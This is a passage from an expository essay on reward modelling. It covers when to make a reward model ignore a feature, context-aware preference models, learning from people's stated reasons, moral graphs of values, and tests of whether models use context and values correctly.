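The designer also needs evidence that the feature is irrelevant in every context where the assistant will use the score. As Kamm's principle implies, a null result in one context is weak evidence about the others. Nobody can test every context, so it is best to test those where someone would be most likely to care about the feature. Each context also needs enough pairs. With 100 pairs in one context, the margin of error on an even split is about 10 percentage points either way. If the designer spreads the same 100 pairs over ten contexts, the margin in each is about 32 points, and a feature that four people in five care about could easily look irrelevant. The constraint should cover only the contexts for which the designer has evidence.

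The remaining consideration is the cost of a mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the feature is a reason in the context at hand, $L$ the harm of removing it if it is one, and $K$ the harm of leaving it in if it is not. Constraining the feature has the lower expected cost if $pL<(1-p)K$, or equivalently if

$$p<\frac{K}{K+L}.$$

If removing a real reason is ten times as harmful as keeping a spurious one, the designer should constrain the feature only when $p$ is below about 9 per cent. If it is fifty times as harmful, the limit is about 2 per cent. These probabilities will be rough guesses, but writing them down lets other people see them, and those people may know of a context the designer has missed.

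Applied to four features, the procedure might give the following results:

| Feature | Is it a reason? | Where it might matter | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock opening phrase | Almost certainly not | Hardly anywhere | Constrain everywhere |
| Length of a correct maths solution | Not for correctness | Students who need every step | Constrain only when marking answers |
| Foreign name of the reader | Not an acceptable one | Questions about the name itself | Constrain, with that exception |
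| Bluntness of feedback | Yes, for and against | Professionals and mourners | Leave free |

The table omits agreement with the user because the feature is badly defined. It covers both confirming a true claim and endorsing a false one, and the flattery test failed because it penalised both. The designer should split such a feature before deciding whether to constrain it. Agreement with a false claim is a good candidate for the constraint when the user wants facts, though a novelist who asks for help with a character's mistaken beliefs could reasonably object. Agreement with a true claim should stay unconstrained, as should agreement on matters of taste until there is evidence about what people want from it.

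## Giving the model the context and checking that it uses it

Leaving bluntness unconstrained doesn't teach a reward model when people want it. The model needs to know the context and learn a rule that relates context to how much weight people give bluntness. If the same rule holds everywhere, the designer gets the stability that an invariance constraint was meant to provide, without discarding bluntness.

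### Adapting to an environment instead of ignoring it

*Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) makes the general case for giving a model the context. It argues that invariance methods discard everything specific to an environment, including too much of what a prediction needs. Large language models instead adapt to the context. If a prompt asks for a poem about gravitational fields and specifies the reader, they write a different poem for a teenager than for a physics graduate.

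Gupta and colleagues train other predictors to adapt in a similar way. Their method, in-context risk minimisation, predicts the label of a case from the case itself and the earlier cases from the same environment:

$$\hat y_i = h(x_i;\; x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The earlier cases have no labels, but they may reveal which environment the model is in. Gupta and colleagues prove that with no earlier cases, the best predictor that can use such cases is the one ordinary pooled training would find. As the number of cases grows, this predictor approaches the best one for the model's environment, provided the cases reveal which environment that is.

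In the feedback example, suppose the model thinks with probability $p$ that the user is a professional and not a mourner. The weight on bluntness that minimises its expected squared error is

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1.$$

At $p=0.5$ the weight is 0.5, the same as the pooled weight. If the user has already sent two grant reports, $p$ might rise to 0.9 and the weight to 1.7. If she has sent a eulogy and a letter of condolence, $p$ might fall to 0.1 and the weight to −0.7.

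The earlier texts help only if professionals and mourners send different kinds of text. The new environment also can't be too unfamiliar. For normally distributed features, Gupta and colleagues guarantee good predictions in new environments that are closer to a training environment than to any training environment with its two labels swapped. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a group whose approval and disapproval look like the reverse of a familiar group's. This is expected because unlabelled cases show what people are judging but not how they judge it.

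### Stating the context, then judging within it

A designer can also describe the context to the model in words. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) start from Amartya Sen's distinction between basic value judgements, which are supposed to apply in all circumstances, and non-basic ones, which are not. They think that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons annotators make are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. This might help explain why two annotators agree on only about 65 per cent of comparisons.

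Their remedy is to identify the context first and then judge the responses within it. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference between two responses' scores in context $c$, let $\hat\Delta$ be the model's estimate of that difference, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model assumes. The error then satisfies

$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

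Suppose one comment is a unit blunter than another but otherwise the same, and its true value to a professional is 2 higher. The model estimates this difference at 1.8 for professionals and −0.9 for mourners. If it mistakes a professional for a mourner, its error is 2.9, of which 0.2 comes from misjudging professionals and 2.7 from getting the context wrong. Collecting more comparisons from professionals could remove only the 0.2.

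To test whether models use a stated context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two responses and two contexts that favour different responses. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. If the essay is for a nutrition class, the response about vitamins is better, and if it is for a business competition, the response about sales is better. A model that ignores the context gets half of these right. In a check of 100 examples of each type, people agreed with the labels at least 95 per cent of the time.

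An ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly in 86.7 per cent of cases when the context was a one-sentence criterion, but in 74.9 per cent when it was a description of the user's situation. After further training on examples of both types, it reached 98.5 and 96.2 per cent. On a set of prompts not included in that training, accuracy rose from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent, so part of the gain was specific to the style of the training examples.

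Other models made little use of the context. In one test, the context included a request for bad examples and an instruction to rate poor responses highly. A small Llama 3 model still agreed with the original preferences 86.5 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 29.3 per cent for the retrained reward model. On a dataset of real users' votes, even the retrained model agreed 51.8 per cent of the time, when it should have disagreed with most of the votes.

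Finding the right context seems to be the harder step. The context behind real users' votes is unknown, so GPT-4 guessed one for each prompt. This raised the retrained model's accuracy only from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. When GPT-4 was shown which response the user had chosen before it described the context, accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent. Context may matter a great deal in these data, but GPT-4 may also have revealed the user's choice in its description. Pitis and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a "context" could just name the preferred response.

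A profile of the user may be easier to find, because one profile applies to many prompts. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses on behalf of five invented users. The retrained model predicted 52.8 per cent of these choices with no profile, 76.2 per cent with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3 per cent with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo both made the choices and inferred the profiles, so profiles of real people may be harder to infer.

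Newer methods give the model examples of a person's choices instead of a written profile. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats these examples as evidence about a criterion they share, and estimates a distribution for the probability of the next choice, so the model can express uncertainty. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adds how long people took to choose, since a quick choice usually suggests a strong preference. The paper proves that response times make it possible to identify the reward behind a new person's choices.

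A model may use one part of the context and neglect another. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models information about a user's values, preferred style or both. General language models acting as judges gained more from the information about values, while specialised reward models did better with style. Averaging over both kinds of information would hide this difference.

### Weights that vary with the context

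When a language model reads a description of the context, it is hard to see how the description affects the score. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose a design in which the effect is visible. One part of the model scores each option $e$ on each value, and another part turns a description of the context $c$ into weights for person $j$. The overall score is

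$$A_j(c,e)=\sum_i w_{j,i}(c)\,A_i(e),$$

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Everyone in a society shares the value scores $A_i$, but the weights differ between people and contexts.

Suppose a driver cares about ecology and security. One route scores 0.9 on ecology and 0.4 on security, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. On a leisure trip, with weights of 0.7 for ecology and 0.3 for security, the totals are 0.75 and 0.45, so she takes the greener route. On a business trip, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the totals are 0.50 and 0.70, so she takes the more secure one. A designer can see how the weights changed and ask her whether that change is right.

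The design can still give the wrong explanation, because the value scores don't depend on the context. A blunt sentence gets the same cruelty score whether it is said to a professional or a mourner. The model could fit both people's choices only by treating professionals as caring less about cruelty, and it might then recommend other kinds of cruelty to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave context-dependent value scores and tests on real data to future work.

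*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns shared value scores and separate weights for groups of people, not for contexts. In a simulated fire rescue with five true sets of weights, the method usually found four groups and predicted 96.8 per cent of the simulated people's comparisons. In a driving simulation with fourteen sets, it found between four and six groups but still predicted 90.8 per cent. A model can therefore be accurate without finding all the differences in what people value, and some of those it misses may rarely affect a choice.

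*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), which reports the robot-and-stove experiment, describes a method for asking people directly how context affects a feature. A person sees two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. She can also answer that they are equivalent, for instance because the stove is off in both. The robot uses her answers to adjust each feature for the context, then learns how she trades off the adjusted features. In simulations, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy.

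An answer of "equivalent" works like a very small invariance constraint. The robot learns from it that a difference doesn't matter, but only for the feature and situations in the question.

### Learning from the reasons people give

People can also explain their choices. A system called ReCouPLe learns from comparisons that come with a short reason, such as "because the cube is larger". Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*.

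The system represents a clip of the robot's behaviour as a list of numbers $\phi$, the task as $\theta$ and the reason as $\psi$. The clip's reward is $\phi^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi=\phi_\parallel+\phi_\perp,\qquad \phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

The reward likewise splits into a part that the reason explains and a remainder. Suppose size contributes 3 to the chosen clip's reward and 1 to the rejected clip's, while colour contributes 2 and 0. Ordinary training uses only the total lead of 4. ReCouPLe trains the lead of 2 from size to predict the choice by itself. The stricter of its two versions also penalises the squared difference in the remainder, here $(2-0)^2=4$, which pushes colour's contributions to the two rewards closer together.

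In the main test, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube was always the same colour, and in the test the colours were swapped. For picking up the cube, with two tasks in training, accuracy was 60.0 per cent with ordinary training on both tasks and 82.0 per cent with the strict version of ReCouPLe. When the models worked from camera images, the figures were 16.7 and 70.7 per cent. The ordinary model had evidently learned to look for the colour. Even when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, ReCouPLe's accuracy on the non-image version of the task was 78.3 per cent. With four training tasks, however, it was slightly worse than ordinary training at judging which cube to pull.

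The strict version in effect requires invariance to everything the person did not mention, which is too strict if she had several reasons but gave only one. A looser version requires only that the stated reason explain more of the lead than the remainder does. In a test with several possible reasons and a misleading background colour, the looser version was right 79.3 per cent of the time on one task and 90.0 per cent on another, compared with 71.3 and 76.0 per cent for the strict version.

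All the choices and reasons in these experiments came from a computer program, and in the cube tasks the stated reason was always the true one. People's stated reasons are less reliable. In the trolley study by Hauser and Mikhail, most people couldn't give a reason that explained their own pattern of answers. Someone may say she chose an answer because it was clear when she chose it because it agreed with her. ReCouPLe would then train its measure of clarity to predict agreement. Some of these cases could be caught by comparing people's stated reasons with their choices between responses that differ in only one respect.

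### Asking people which value is wiser

A reason for one choice doesn't show which reason should take priority when several conflict. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) put this question to 500 Americans chosen to match the US population in age, sex and politics. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked each of them how an assistant should respond to a contentious message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

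People often began with a slogan, so the chatbot asked what they had paid attention to in their own choices. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, and tried to include only those that mattered for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a talk with a close friend needs it to be open and wants it to allow an intimate conversation, but only the second reveals something about her values.

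The researchers then built a moral graph, which links values cards by context. Participants read a story about a person who, in a certain context, such as advising someone in distress, used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. They then said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. The wiser value may express what really mattered about the other, or balance the other against a further concern.

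If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added an arrow to the graph from the old value to the new one. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If some people think A is wiser than B and others think D is wiser than A, the votes for A also count toward D's rank.

The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Eighty-nine per cent of participants considered it fair even if their own value was not ranked highest. In one example, a value from a woman who had herself considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly under a simple count of votes.

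Unlike an invariance constraint, the moral graph can keep a value that applies in only one context. It also lets participants decide which differences between contexts justify a different response, a decision that Broome's rule requires.

However, a language model wrote both the contexts and the stories, and the researchers instructed it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants could disagree, but a well-told story may have persuaded some of them. One could test this by showing other participants an equally sympathetic story about the reverse change. If most of them approved of that change too, the arrow would reflect the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias their method.

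They also tested whether values carry over to new situations. Participants were as likely to endorse values from other questions (38.3 per cent) as values from their own question (38.2 per cent). But the software showed them values similar to the one they had already expressed, which probably made the transfer look easier than it is. The researchers did not train a model on the graph and left that to later work.

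### What supplying context costs

Nobody can list every context in advance. When a model can't tell which context it is in, it will tend to use something like the pooled weight, which made the assistant blunter with mourners. Asking the user is safer, at least when the likely contexts call for opposite answers.

Each added detail also leaves less data per context. Ten yes-or-no facts about the user and the task can combine in 1,024 ways. If a developer spreads 50,000 comparisons evenly across them, each combination gets about 49, and the margin of error on an even split is 14 percentage points. A model can pool data from similar contexts, but only by assuming, for example, that being in a hurry affects doctors and lawyers in the same way. This is another invariance assumption, now about the effects of context instead of the features of the response. The data must also include similar responses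 in different contexts, or the model can't separate the effect of the context from the effect of the response.

Finally, context can introduce new spurious features. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt worry about a model that weights values one way at 9:00 and another at 9:01. They suggest limiting how many contexts can change the weights and using rules or groups of contexts that people can inspect.

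Flattery is a more serious problem, because it can look like sensitivity to context. If the description of a user includes her politics, and annotators like responses that agree with them, the model can learn to favor conservative answers for conservatives and progressive answers for progressives. A speechwriter may want this, but it is flattery when the user asks whether a vaccine works. A designer therefore has to decide where each fact about the user may affect the score, as with features of the response.

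### Testing relevant and irrelevant changes separately

A designer can check whether a model uses the context properly with two sets of paired cases. In one set, the two cases differ in something that should not affect the verdict, such as the user's name. In the other, they differ in something that should reverse it, such as whether the user is a professional or a mourner. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs of each kind:

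| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its verdict after an irrelevant change | 98 | 90 |
| Keeps its verdict after a relevant change | 80 | 15 |
| Keeps its verdict overall | 89% | 52.5% |
| Responds correctly overall | 59% | 87.5% |

Someone who measured only consistency would choose Model A, although it misses 80 of the 100 changes that matter and Model B misses 15. The last row counts the model as correct when it keeps its verdict after an irrelevant change or reverses it after a relevant one. This assumes that the model judged the first case in each pair correctly, which a designer should also check.

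Even the last row can mislead, because it gives equal weight to relevant and irrelevant changes. Suppose that only 5 per cent of changes in use are relevant. Model A then responds wrongly to $0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.80$, or 5.9 per cent of changes, and Model B to 10.3 per cent. Model B makes fewer mistakes only if more than about 11 per cent of changes are relevant. Below that level, it may still be the better choice if missing a relevant change does more harm than responding to an irrelevant one, as when an assistant fails to notice that someone is grieving. The designer therefore needs both scores to choose between the models.

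The pairs have to be fair, too. If relevant changes rewrite a whole paragraph and irrelevant ones replace one word, a model can pass by reacting to the size of the edit. The two sets should therefore contain edits of similar length. Several people should judge whether each change ought to affect the verdict, and pairs on which they disagree are better left out. (Crome's training pairs draw a similar distinction, but without human judges.)

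*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether reward models that adapt to individual users respond to relevant changes in context. A model is given examples of a person's choices and predicts which response she would prefer in a new case. The researchers then reverse her preferences in the examples, leaving every prompt and response unchanged, and measure how often the prediction reverses. They keep only reversals that, by the rules of the dataset, also reverse her preference in the new case, and only cases that the model initially got right. Because the texts stay the same, the model can pass only by using the person's choices. But a model that changed its answer whenever anything in the examples changed would also get a perfect score. Shuffling the order of the examples, which shouldn't affect the prediction, would identify such a model.

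### Whether models learn a person's values or her tastes

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether language models attribute a person's choices to her values or to her tastes. Each model first reads a series of choices by one user in which a value always goes together with a matter of taste. For example, she might always choose an option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then predicts whether she will choose a harm-avoiding option in informal language or a justice-promoting option in formal language. If it predicts the first, it has followed the value rather than the style.

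The values came from W. D. Ross's list of basic duties and a widely used psychological theory of values, and the scenarios came from fields such as healthcare, law and finance. Across more than 100,000 answers, the nine models followed the underlying value 30 per cent of the time. Every model was below 50 per cent, and larger models generally did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that reasoning drew more attention to surface features, which the models often mentioned in their explanations.

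The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old, so these figures may not apply to current models. The figures also depend on whether the "shallow" features are really shallow. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people to rate candidate features from −2 for a deep value to 2 for a shallow preference. The features intended as shallow averaged 0.34, and those intended as deep averaged −0.98. After the researchers selected the twenty best candidates, raters who chose either deep or shallow classified 90 per cent of items as intended.

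But people rated these features in general, and a feature that is shallow in general may matter a great deal in a particular context. One published example, about software for reviewing contracts, treats the choice between software that adapts to its users and software that always works the same way as shallow. A lawyer could have a serious reason to want the same clause analyzed the same way every time. Formal language can also be more than a matter of taste in a courtroom or a letter of condolence. It would be better for people to rate each feature within the scenario where it appears.

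The user's earlier choices don't settle the answer either, because the value and the style always go together and both explanations fit every example. A model that follows the style is consistent with the data, and its choice shows which explanation it defaults to when both fit. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that this setup is a worst case and that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates. Their studies with human participants checked the materials but didn't ask people to infer a user's value from her choices, so it isn't clear how often people would follow the value.

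The test would be more decisive if it included a few examples in which the value and the style favour different choices. Suppose a model initially gives the two explanations equal probability, and gives the user a 90 per cent chance of acting on the true one. Each such example in which she follows the value multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, so two make them 81 to 1. Forty examples in which the value and the style favour the same choice would leave the odds even, which may be why the number of examples made almost no difference in the benchmark. If a model still followed the style after several examples that distinguished it from the value, it would be failing to use evidence about what the user values.
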